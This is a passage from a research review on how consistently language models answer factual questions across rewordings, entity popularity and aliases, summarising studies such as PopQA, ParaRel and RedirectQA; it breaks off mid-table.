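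In a more recent study, Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked two small chat models from 2024 for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They counted a list as correct only if all three items were:

| Request | Subjects | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cities in a country | 168 | 73% | 69% |
| Three songs by an artist | 2,077 | 13% | 10% |
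| Three films with an actor | 8,790 | 15% | 11% |

This is a strict test. If the items were right or wrong independently of each other, Llama's 73% would mean about 90% accuracy on a single city, and its 13% would mean about 50% on a single song. The scoring also required an exact match, so "Mission: Impossible" was marked wrong if the answer key had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Yan and Jia suggest that outdated answer keys and obscure artists and actors lowered the scores further.

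All four studies scored lists against an answer key. None measured how much one model's lists overlap when the question is worded differently, which would be the most direct test of consistency on many-valued relations.

### How a model produces a list

Yan and Jia mainly studied how a model lists several answers without repeating itself. Both of their models have 32 layers and keep a separate internal state for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. The model uses the last token's state to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks the token with the highest score.

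They considered two possible mechanisms. The model could use its earlier answers to steer its search, so that it only retrieves a new one. Or it could retrieve all its answers every time and then hold back those it has already given. Their results support the second, which they call promote-then-suppress. When the model has listed Beijing and needs a second Chinese city, it works roughly as follows:

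1. In the early layers, MLPs process the word "China" where it stands in the request. In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the last token.
2. From the middle layers onward, MLPs at the last token raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, even though Beijing is already on the list.
3. From around layer 28, attention to the earlier answer lowers Beijing's score, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.
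4. In the last few layers, attention at the last token raises the scores of all three cities again, but raises Shanghai's the most.

The first of the four methods that supplied the evidence, early decoding, translates the output of each layer's attention or MLP into scores for words. It showed that MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step of the list, while attention in the late layers lowered the scores of answers already given. This was the main reason for preferring the second mechanism, because Beijing's score should not have risen at the second step if the model only retrieved new answers.

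Early decoding can't show whether the model relies on these signals, so Yan and Jia also used causal tracing. They scrambled the representation of the country's name, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then restored the normal output of one part of the model at a time. The best restorations raised the probability of the correct answer by at least about 0.55. Scrambling the earlier answers gave similar results, so the model depends on both the country's name and the earlier answers.

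The other two methods show what the model does with each part of the text. Token Lens, which Yan and Jia developed, decodes only the information that attention takes from chosen tokens. When they applied it to an earlier answer, that answer's score was negative in the late layers, so attention to "Beijing" makes the model less likely to repeat "Beijing". To study the MLPs, they blocked attention from the last token to the earlier answers and compared the MLPs' output before and after. This showed that the MLPs normally use earlier answers both to suppress those answers and to promote new ones, so having "Beijing" on the list helps the model produce "Shanghai".

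The study only includes lists with three correct items, so the mechanism may differ when a model makes mistakes. "All answers" means the three that the model went on to give, so the results don't show that it promotes every Chinese city it knows. Early decoding is less reliable for the early layers. Yan and Jia used one prompt for each combination of model and dataset, so they did not test whether the mechanism works the same way under other wordings.

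### Why the first answer might change with the wording

The following explanation is therefore an inference from the mechanism. When a model gives its first answer, it has no earlier answers to suppress. If it promotes several correct answers at once, it gives the one with the highest score. When the top two scores are close, even a slight effect of the wording could reverse their order without changing the model's knowledge of either fact.

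The probabilities that Petroni and colleagues published for BERT-large in 2019 include such close scores. For the official language of Mauritius, the model gave English 55% and French 41%, so a wording that favoured French by a factor of 1.4 would change the answer. By contrast, for the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, it gave Paris, the correct answer, 61% and London 3%. A wording would have to favour London by a factor of about 20 to change that answer.

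But close scores can also mean that a model doesn't know the answer. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence about 17% each as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who can only have been born in one of them. A changed first answer doesn't by itself show which is the case.

Complete lists of answers could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the wording only changes the order of answers that the model knows, the same correct answers should appear on its lists under every wording. If the model is guessing, different wordings should bring in different wrong answers. The results from BERT-large suggest that both happen, since changing the prompt changed the quality of its lists as well as their first answers. Measuring how much the lists overlap across wordings could show whether this is also true of current chat models.

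## Do models answer more consistently about well-known entities?

Researchers have repeatedly found that models answer more accurately about well-known entities. Singhania and colleagues blamed obscure subjects for BERT-large's poor results at naming the neighbours of states and provinces. There is much less evidence on whether answers about well-known entities also depend less on the wording of the question, as is commonly claimed.

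### Four ways to measure popularity

**Page views** are the easiest measure to obtain. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of Wikipedia pages to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on entities of widely varying popularity. They chose page views because finding every mention of an entity in billions of words takes a great deal of computation. But page views count readers rather than mentions, and a new film may attract many readers before anyone has written much about it.

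EntityQuestions, an earlier dataset, measures an entity's popularity by counting the Wikipedia links to its page. Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to link only the first mention in an article, so this count misses most repeated mentions.

**Wikidata statements** are the facts Wikidata records about an entity. Their number depends on how much volunteers and automated imports have added, which may differ from how much people write about the entity.

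**Mentions in training text** are hard to count even when the text is public. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about the American football player Josh Allen, which refers to his team first as the "Buffalo Bills" and then as "Buffalo" and "the team". A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses the later mentions, while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal.

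To get better counts, they labelled the entities in English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the text. The labels came from existing links and two programs. One program uses context to identify which entity a name refers to, and the other connects expressions such as "the team" to the name they stand for. Together, the links and programs found 400 million mentions, of which 115 million (about 29%) came from links.

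They then compared this method with simple text searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether the passages found were really about the entity. Their method found more correct passages for 66 to 80% of the entities, depending on the search it was compared with. Adding aliases made the searches worse. For example, "City of Light" is an alias of Buffalo, New York, but searching for it also finds passages about Paris. Precision was 27% for a search that included aliases and ignored capital letters, compared with 84% for an exact search for the canonical name and over 97% for the labelled text.

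Gottesman and colleagues also found that, of the measures they tested, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer best predicted whether a model answered PopQA questions correctly. It did better than page views or the number of mentions of either entity alone, even for models trained on much more than Wikipedia. This makes sense, because a singer may appear in thousands of passages of which only a handful mention her birthplace. How the passages refer to the two entities may matter too. Among the most frequent pairs, explicit names made up a larger share of mentions for facts the model got right than for facts it got wrong.

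### How accuracy changes with popularity

PopQA covers 16 relations, with one question template for each. Mallen and colleagues marked an answer as right if it contained any correct object listed in Wikidata. The best of the ten models they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller open model, answered 16% of those 4,000 correctly. Larger models had mainly learned more about popular entities.

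Around the same time, Kandpal and colleagues found that models were more accurate when the entities in the question and the answer appeared together more often in the training text. The effect is large in small models. OLMo-2 1B, which Gottesman and colleagues used for comparison, answered 14% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 74% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

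These are all older or small models. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested newer ones by asking them to list everything they knew about an entity. They measured the precision and recall of the lists against Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. In a test from June 2026, they divided entities into three groups by number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each:

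| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 recalled more about the most popular entities, but web documents supported a smaller share of its statements about them. This doesn't necessarily mean it makes more mistakes about famous entities. The models were told to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In a separate test, asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists lowered its precision from 66% to between 52% and 55%. An unsupported statement can also be true, since a few web documents cover only a small part of what people have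 written about a famous person. In the main test, the documents contradicted 5% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted 28%.

The fall in precision is also fairly small. With 500 statements checked per group, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, probably more because many statements concern the same entity. The rise in recall is much clearer.

The benchmark only includes entities with at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so even the least popular group leaves out the most obscure entities. This may be one reason GPT-5.4's recall was the same in the two lower groups.

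### Similarity between repeated runs

In an earlier paper, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the same researchers, Giordano and Razniewski, studied how much a model's account of a topic changes from one run to the next. They asked GPT-4.1 mini for all the facts it had about a starting entity, such as Hammurabi for ancient Babylon, then asked about each entity named in the answer, and continued until no new entities appeared. They did this ten times for each of three topics: Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 stock index.

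The runs used the same prompts and the model's least random setting, but their results still differed. On average, 58% of the entities in one Babylon run had a close match in another. The figure rose with popularity, from 49% for entities not in Wikidata to 72% for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. For the DAX companies, it rose from 50% to 81% in the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78% in the most popular.

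These runs show how stable the model's output is when nobody changes the wording. Giordano and Razniewski also varied other parts of the set-up for Babylon:

| What differed between runs | Entities with a close match | Did the wording change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | No |
| Starting entity | 58% | Only the first subject |
| More random sampling | 57% | No |
| Model | 50% | No |
| Language | 22%, or 28% after translation into English | Yes, by translation |

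Giordano and Razniewski report that similarity rose with popularity in all these settings. Only the change of language resembles a rewording, but it also changes the entities' names, and the model may draw on different training text in each language. They left rewording within one language to future work.

Giordano and Razniewski's measure also differs from paraphrase consistency because it records whether an entity turns up at all. Popular entities may turn up more reliably simply because more other entities lead to them. They examined 20 entities that appeared in one run but not in another, and the main reason for the absences was that the second run had missed the entity that led to them. If each route to an entity has a 50% chance of appearing in a run, an entity with one route turns up half the time, but one with three independent routes turns up 87.5% of the time, even if the model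 has learned no more about it.

Giordano and Razniewski also compare the facts listed for individual entities across runs, but they describe only three examples. The number of facts the model listed for Hammurabi varied from 14 in one run to 40 in another. All 14 were among the 40, so the model had left facts out but had not contradicted itself. For the goddess Ereshkigal, seven of the ten runs shared exactly the same ten facts. The model listed facts about the Celestial Bull in only two runs.

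The repeated runs also provide a baseline for testing how wording affects answers. If a model's answers change when it receives the same question twice, some of the disagreement between its answers to two paraphrases is not caused by the change in wording.

### A study that reports the opposite

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, report that answers to popular questions vary more with the wording than answers to less popular ones. They tested the 2023 Llama 2 models on PopQA questions, with ten wordings per relation. Each prompt began with 16 solved examples of the same relation.

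They gave each answer an F1 score for how well its words matched the accepted answers and calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores for each question. In their plot for the screenwriters of films, this standard deviation rose with popularity in all four models shown. They give no correlation or other summary figure, and the plot covers only this relation.

The standard deviation shows how much the quality of the answers varies, but not whether the answers agree. If a model names ten different wrong screenwriters, every score is 0 and so is the standard deviation. If each answer is either completely right or completely wrong, and a is the share that are right, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)). This is highest when half the answers are right. The table compares it with pairwise agreement for some possible results:

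| Answers to ten wordings | Standard deviation of scores | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different wrong names | 0 | 0% |
| The same wrong name ten times | 0 | 100% |
| Three right, seven different wrong names | 0.46 | 7% |
| Seven right, three different wrong names | 0.46 | 47% |
| Ten right | 0 | 100% |

If a model gives ten different wrong names for an obscure film and seven right answers out of ten for a famous one, agreement rises from 0% to 47%. The standard deviation also rises, so Bajpai and colleagues would count the famous film as the less consistent case.

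This probably explains much of their result. Screenwriters are hard for small models, and Gottesman and colleagues found that their model did poorly on them. If Llama 2 gets almost no obscure screenwriters right under any wording, the standard deviation has to start near zero, and it will tend to rise as the model gets some answers right. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern during training, when their model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts, and it could only forget facts it had already learned.

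Even when a question was popular, Llama 2 often got it right under some wordings and wrong under others. The formula suggests that wording affects accuracy most for entities that a model partly knows, rather than for the most obscure ones.

Some of the ten wordings also change the question. Those for capitals include "What is the primary city in" a place and a question about which urban centre has a central role there. A model that knows Turkey well could correctly answer Istanbul to these and Ankara when asked for the capital, while a model that knows only one city in an obscure region would name that city every time. Loose paraphrases can therefore make a model look less consistent about the places it knows best.

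Another problem is that Bajpai and colleagues measured popularity by averaging the page views of the subject and the answer. A film with 1,000 views and a writer with 99,000 therefore get the same score as a film and a writer with 50,000 each, although the model may know much less about the first film.

Bajpai and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity across different wordings of the same question, using five groups of 50 questions for each relation. They measured the similarity of the numbers that each feed-forward network computes in its first step. In the middle layers, these numbers were less similar across wordings for popular questions. They describe this as the model retrieving different facts, but different patterns of activity can lead to the same answer.

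The paper's own results for capitals suggest that answers were more consistent for popular questions. In the final layers, the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer had a higher average probability across the ten wordings when the question was popular. When the correct answer has a high probability under most wordings, most of the answers will also agree.

### Comparing the answers directly

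In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a measure that avoids the problem with the standard deviation. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, seven paraphrases of each question and had another language model group matching answers. They multiplied each group's share of the answers by the logarithm of that share and added up the results. The score is 0 when all seven answers match and about −1.95 when all seven differ.

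They called this score memory strength because they assumed that a model gives the same answer repeatedly when it remembers a fact well, though a model can also repeat a wrong answer. Their highest category runs from −0.25 to 0. One different answer out of seven lowers the score to −0.41, so this category contains only questions on which all the answers matched.

Li and colleagues applied the score to PopQA and to Natural Questions, a set of human-written questions about generally better-known subjects. They describe GPT-4 as having strong memory on Natural Questions, which fits the common summary. But comparing the two datasets can't isolate the effect of popularity, because they also ask for different kinds of facts and were paraphrased differently. Li and colleagues reworded each Natural Questions item separately, but used the same set of templates for all PopQA questions about a relation.

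The paper's main analysis groups questions by memory strength and examines whether the model accepts evidence that contradicts its answer. Grouping the PopQA questions by page views and comparing the groups' scores would test the effect of popularity much more directly.

### What else changes with popularity

Even that comparison would need to account for other differences between popular and obscure entities, starting with the relations they are asked about. When Bajpai and colleagues divided PopQA into five levels of popularity, only seven of its 16 relations had at least 50 questions at every level. Comparing all the popular questions with all the obscure ones therefore also compares different mixtures of relations. Consistency varied widely between relations in ParaRel, so the difference in mixture could by itself create or hide an apparent effect of popularity.

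Popular entities also tend to have more recorded facts. If Wikidata lists five occupations for a famous person and one for an obscure person, the extra correct answers raise accuracy for the famous person but can lower pairwise agreement.

Popular entities usually have more names, and a simple string comparison counts a switch between two names for the same entity as a change of answer. Whether the model recognises the subject may also depend on how often each name appears in the training text.

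Popularity may matter less for consistency when a subject's name gives away the answer, as with "Nokia N9". Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on the country relation was high and did not rise with popularity, and they suggest that models often guessed the country from the subject's name. Such guesses may be consistent even when the subject is obscure.

Three effects would tend to hide a real consistency advantage for popular entities. Extra correct answers and extra names make models look less consistent about popular entities than they are, and easy guesses make them look more consistent about obscure ones. Place of birth would be a good relation for testing this, because each person has only one and PopQA has enough questions about it at all five levels of popularity. The scoring would only need to treat answers such as Glasgow and Scotland as compatible.

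## On obscure entities, does consistency follow accuracy?

Models get fewer facts right about obscure entities, but whether they are also less consistent depends on how their wrong answers are distributed. Suppose two models each name an obscure person's birthplace correctly 10% of the time. The first gives the same wrong place the other 90% of the time, so its expected agreement, the sum of the squared shares of its answers, is 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%. The second spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong places, so each of its ten answers has a 10% share and its expected agreement is 10 × 0.1², or 10%.

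A score of 82% would be higher than the 71% that LLaMA 65B averaged on ParaRel*, even though the model is nearly always wrong. Taking the majority answer across several wordings of the question wouldn't help. With nine wordings, the right answer would be in the majority for fewer than one in 1,000 facts.

### Facts a model always, sometimes or never gets right

In ParaRel, accuracy and agreement correlate strongly (0.67 to 0.82, depending on the model), which suggests that real models behave more like the model whose errors scatter. But the correlation is probably across relations, so it doesn't show what happens within a relation as the entities become more obscure.

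Comparing individual facts is more useful here. BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of pairs for facts it got right under at least one wording, and in 48.1% for facts it never got right. The gap was between 12 and 17 percentage points for all seven models that Elazar and colleagues tested.

The group with the higher score mixes two very different kinds of fact. It includes the facts that BERT-large got right under every wording, for which agreement is 100% by definition. We can use this to estimate its agreement on the facts it got right only sometimes:

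| BERT-large's answers | Share of facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | 29.5% | 100% |
| Right under some wordings | 36.2% | about 37% |
| Right under no wording | 34.3% | 48.1% |

The 37% is rough because the published scores are averages over relations, but the same calculation puts the sometimes-right facts below the never-right facts for all seven models.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a model answers correctly under four of eight wordings, at most 43% of the pairs of answers can match, because every right answer differs from every wrong one. A model that is always wrong can still give the same answer every time.

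Agreement between a model's answers may not fall steadily as entities become more obscure. It could fall as the model goes from always giving the correct answer to giving it only sometimes, then rise again where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Elazar and colleagues did not sort their facts by popularity, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Agreement without accuracy

Among the RoBERTa models trained on small amounts of text, the one trained on 1 million tokens was the least accurate, yet its answers agreed more often (37% of pairs) than those of the models trained on 10 or 100 million tokens (30% and 32%).

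Most of the agreement between the model's answers must have come from repeated errors. If it was right about 11% of the time under every wording, both answers could be right in at most 11% of pairs. At least 26 points of its agreement, or 70% of the total, therefore came from matching wrong answers. The model also had far fewer parameters than the others, which Elazar and colleagues consider a possible explanation, so the amount of text may not be the cause.

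Training can also produce agreement without knowledge. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations, penalising it when two wordings of the same fact led to different probabilities for the candidate answers. They also kept BERT's usual training task of predicting hidden words. On 25 other relations, agreement rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%.

Using the penalty without the usual training raised agreement to 80.8% but lowered accuracy to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the relation's most common object would have scored. Matching answers satisfy the penalty whether they are right or wrong.

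### Guessing from a name

A question about a fact the model hasn't learned may still contain clues that stay the same when the wording changes, such as the entity's name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. The model answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. Its fifth answer, Albanian for Orane Demazis, is harder to explain from the name.

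To find out how much BERT relied on names, they removed LAMA questions with names that hinted at the answer, in two steps. They first removed questions whose subject's name contained the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Then they prompted BERT for the language, country or city typical of each part of a person's name, and removed the question if the correct answer was among its top three predictions. This second step removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

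BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second, so most of the fall came from names that contain the answer. The effect of personal names looks small partly because the average covers many relations that aren't about people.

The names probably caused most of BERT's drop, rather than the remaining questions being harder. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a numerical representation of the entity, learned from Wikipedia, in place of its name, and its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% on the same questions. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that six models built to hold more factual knowledge also lost 6 to 9 points on the Wikidata questions.

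Poerner and colleagues used one wording per relation, so they did not measure whether these guesses stay the same when the question is reworded. They probably do, because Ceccaldi's name sounds Italian in every paraphrase. Such guesses would also affect answers about obscure people most, because the model has little other information about them.

### Guessing a typical answer

A model can also fall back on an answer that is common for the relation. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this with a new set of questions for LAMA's 41 relations. In LAMA, a few objects are the answer to many questions. In the new set, every object of a relation is the answer equally often. BERT-large's predictions barely reflected the difference:

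| Average over relations | LAMA | Evenly spread answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by the model's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so the model had to complete, for example, a sentence about where an unnamed person was born. In more than half of the relations, the probabilities it gave to the possible answers correlated above 0.6 with its predictions for real subjects. They call this guided guessing, because the sentence supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

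This habit makes errors stable only when the same answer is the most likely one however the question is worded. But the likely answers depend on the wording, as they did in the results of Zhao and colleagues. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "used to work in" gave 11% accuracy on LAMA, while "was born in" gave 40%. The second phrase doesn't express the relation, but the answers it favours happen to fit the data better.

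### Choosing the more famous entity

A model can base a guess on an entity's popularity. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. Ranking the rivers by the lengths the models gave was correct more often than the models' direct choices, so the models often failed to use the better information they had.

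Famous rivers tend to be long, so a model could often give the correct answer just by picking the more famous river. To separate this preference from knowledge, the researchers chose comparisons so that the larger entity was the more famous one exactly half the time. They kept this independent of the order of the names, how closely each name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own figures were right.

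Accuracy was still 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger entity was also the more famous one. A ratio of 1.25 would mean, for example, 75% accuracy instead of 60%. The order of the names mattered more. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy almost doubled when the larger entity was in the position the model chose more often.

Relying on fame should make a model's answers consistent even when they are wrong, because rewording the question doesn't change which river is more famous. Relying on the order of the names should make its answers less consistent, because the answer changes when a paraphrase swaps them.

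Lehmann and colleagues chose the most popular entities in each category, so their study does not test obscure ones. Their "internal consistency" measures how often a model's choice fits its own figures, which is different from paraphrase consistency.

### Are right answers more stable than wrong ones?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, compared right and wrong answers directly in 26 models. They took 3,000 questions whose answers should have been in the models' training data from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They wrote another 3,000, about future events and invented people, that no model could have learned the answers to.

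After a model answered a question, they asked it again 20 times as a multiple-choice question. The options were its own answer, three similar but different answers, and "unsure". The consistency score is how often the model chose its own answer again, so picking at random would score 20%. These are the results for some of the models when the prompt included four solved examples:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers, real facts | Wrong answers, unknowable facts |
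|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 57% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 67% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 62% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 75% | 42% |

All 26 models were more consistent when they were right than when they were wrong about a real fact. But models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.78 across models. Larger models repeated their errors more, so a consistent answer from Llama 3 70B was weaker evidence of correctness than the model's high score might suggest.

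The wrong answers about unknowable facts were less stable than those about real ones. This may mean that stable errors often come from something a model has learned, such as a mistaken association. But the questions also differ, since many questions about invented people ask for dates or numbers, which leave more room for different guesses. The 20% for GPT-3.5 is especially hard to interpret because the model declined to answer 95% of the unknowable questions. The score therefore covers only about 160 answers, and the model may have switched from many of those to "unsure".

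Zheng and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it again. Unknowable facts also differ from obscure ones, because an obscure painter has a real birthplace that may appear a few times in the training text, while an invented painter has none. All the models date from April 2024 or earlier.

### What lies behind a confident error

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on the difference between common and obscure facts. It compares five base models, which continue a text, with the chat versions that developers make by training them further. Over about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, the chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from 38 in the base model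 to 596 in the chat version.

Many of these errors persist when the same question is repeated. Huang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each such question ten more times, with some random sampling, and 68% of Mistral's errors and 72% of Qwen's persisted. They did not reword the questions, so these figures do not measure paraphrase consistency.

They also looked at where the right answer stood when a model confidently gave a wrong one. At the start of an answer, the model ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability. The table shows where the first token of the right answer came in this ranking, for 500 confident errors per model:

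| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 81% |

Huang and colleagues treat TriviaQA as a set of common facts and PopQA as a set of long-tail ones. On this reading, the right answer for a common fact usually ranks near the top of the model's possible answers, even when the model confidently gives another. For long-tail facts it ranks lower, so rewording the question is less likely to elicit it. That would make errors about obscure entities harder to detect by paraphrasing.

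There are several reasons to be cautious. PopQA also contains famous entities, and the two datasets contain different kinds of questions. A first token may be only a letter or a common first name, which can rank highly even if the model knows nothing about the person. A rank of 42 is still in the top 0.2% of Mistral's vocabulary. Huang and colleagues describe the right answers as suppressed, but a low rank could equally mean that the model never learned the fact.

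Different tables in the paper give 97, 63 and 1,615 as the number of confident errors made by the base version of Mistral 7B, so the numbers need checking. The chat version makes more confident errors than the base version in all five pairs of models, but the exact ratios may not be reliable.

### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

How much agreement tells us depends on how often a model is right to begin with. Suppose a model gives the same answer under every wording for 90% of the facts it knows and 30% of those it doesn't, and all its stable answers about unknown facts are wrong. The table shows what its stable answers are worth for two groups of entities:

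| | Famous entities | Obscure entities |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 80% | 10% |
| Stable and right | 72% | 9% |
| Stable and wrong | 6% | 27% |
| Stable answers that are right | 92% | 25% |

The model treats known and unknown facts in the same way in both groups, but three quarters of its stable answers about obscure entities are wrong. So even if agreement predicts correctness well on average, as Kissling and colleagues found for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, it may not predict it equally well for obscure entities.

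Agreement across wordings is stronger evidence of knowledge when a guess would be unlikely to produce the same answer. If a model says under every wording that Daniel Ceccaldi's native language was French, it probably knows something about him, because a guess based on his name would be Italian. The same answer for Jean Marais is much weaker evidence, because a model could guess it from his name. Similarly, a small town given as a birthplace is better evidence than Paris, which a model might name for any French actor.

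Researchers can test whether a model is guessing by asking the same questions about an invented person with a similar name, or by leaving the name out. If the answer stays the same, consistent answers about the real person are weak evidence of what the model knows. The wordings should also differ enough to favour different default answers, because near-duplicates are likely to produce the same guess.

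### How to count refusals

A model can also decline to answer, which is often the best response when it doesn't know a fact. But refusals can change an agreement score a great deal. Suppose a model receives ten wordings of the question about Anne Redpath's place of death. It declines six times, answers Edinburgh three times and London once. The ten replies make 45 pairs:

| How the score treats refusals | Matching pairs | Agreement |
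|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary answer | 18 of 45 | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| As a disagreement with everything | 3 of 45 | 7% |

If refusals count as ordinary answers, a model that always refuses gets a perfect consistency score. Excluding refusals avoids this, but then a model's score rises if it refuses the questions on which it would have contradicted itself. Counting every refusal as a disagreement penalises a model for consistently refusing questions it can't answer.

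Reporting refusals separately is better. In the example, the model declined to answer 60% of the wordings, and the answers it did give agreed in 50% of pairs. In 24 of the 45 pairs of wordings (53%), it answered one and declined the other. This is a kind of inconsistency but not a contradiction, because "I don't know" doesn't conflict with "Edinburgh". The report should also include the number of facts that received fewer than two answers, since they have no pairs to compare.

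Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt, so a fair comparison between models also requires giving them the same instructions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced two of the four solved examples with questions answered "unsure", the share of unknowable questions that Llama 3 70B declined or failed to answer rose from 26% to 88%. On real facts, its wrong answers fell from 34% to 19%, but so did its right answers, from 64% to 54%.

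In *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about France, most of the competitive models rarely chose "I don't know", even though it was an option. When given no solved examples, some weak models mostly chose one letter, such as D for Claire 7B. If the options stay in the same order across different wordings of a question, this habit makes a model look consistent even when it can't answer the question. Researchers should therefore shuffle the options between wordings and compare the answers rather than the letters.

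## Does a model give the same answer when an entity goes by another name?

Most tests of factual knowledge use a single name for each entity, usually the title of its Wikipedia article. A model that fails such a test may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but not connected it with the name in the question. RedirectQA, the dataset from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, helps to separate these cases by testing the same fact with different names for the entity. For example, a model that has learned Pelé's occupation may fail when the question uses his birth name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento.

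### How RedirectQA works

The researchers took fact triples from Wikidata for 16 relations, including occupation, place of birth and sport, following the design of PopQA. They dropped subjects that shared a canonical name with another entity, and triples whose subject or object had no Wikipedia page views in 2024. They then sampled 500,000 of the remaining triples and looked up the Wikipedia redirects to each subject's article.

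Some redirects are not alternative names at all. The title of a book may redirect to the article about its author, for instance. Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by category, so the researchers picked 33 categories that clearly contain names and grouped them into three types:

| Type of alias | Includes | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | Birth names, pseudonyms, surnames, initialisms | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 |
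| Spelling variants | Changes to accents, punctuation or capitals | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 |
| Common errors | Misspellings, wrong capitals, wrong names | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 |

They also removed aliases that matched the label of an entity in Wikidata, which should exclude many ambiguous names, and thinned out the largest categories. This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. Each pair asks for one fact, once under the canonical name and once under an alias. (The counts in the table add up to more than 15,888 because some aliases belong to two types.)

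The researchers tested 13 models. Ten came from Pythia, OLMo 2 and OpenSciRef, three families with public training text. The other three were the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt began with 15 solved examples, one from each of the other relations, all with canonical names. An answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name of the right object, so "soccer" was accepted as well as "association football".

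### What counts as consistent

RedirectQA counts a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong, even if they differ. This is fairer than pairwise agreement to relations with several correct answers but, like other scores based on grades, it doesn't show when two wrong answers differ.

The measure also gives high scores to models that are rarely right. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time under each name, and the two results are independent. Both answers are right in 0.05², or 0.25%, of pairs and both are wrong in 0.95², or 90.25%, so the measure counts the model as consistent on 90.5% of pairs.

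The researchers therefore report the pairs in two groups, according to whether the model was right under the canonical name. When it was right, the pair is consistent only if the model is also right under the alias. In the example, this happens just 5% of the time, a problem that was not visible in the high overall score. When the model was wrong under the canonical name, consistency only means that it was wrong again, and the more interesting cases are those where it is right under the alias.

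A pilot experiment with Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023 with 12 billion parameters, shows both groups. The researchers added redirects to PopQA and compared 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
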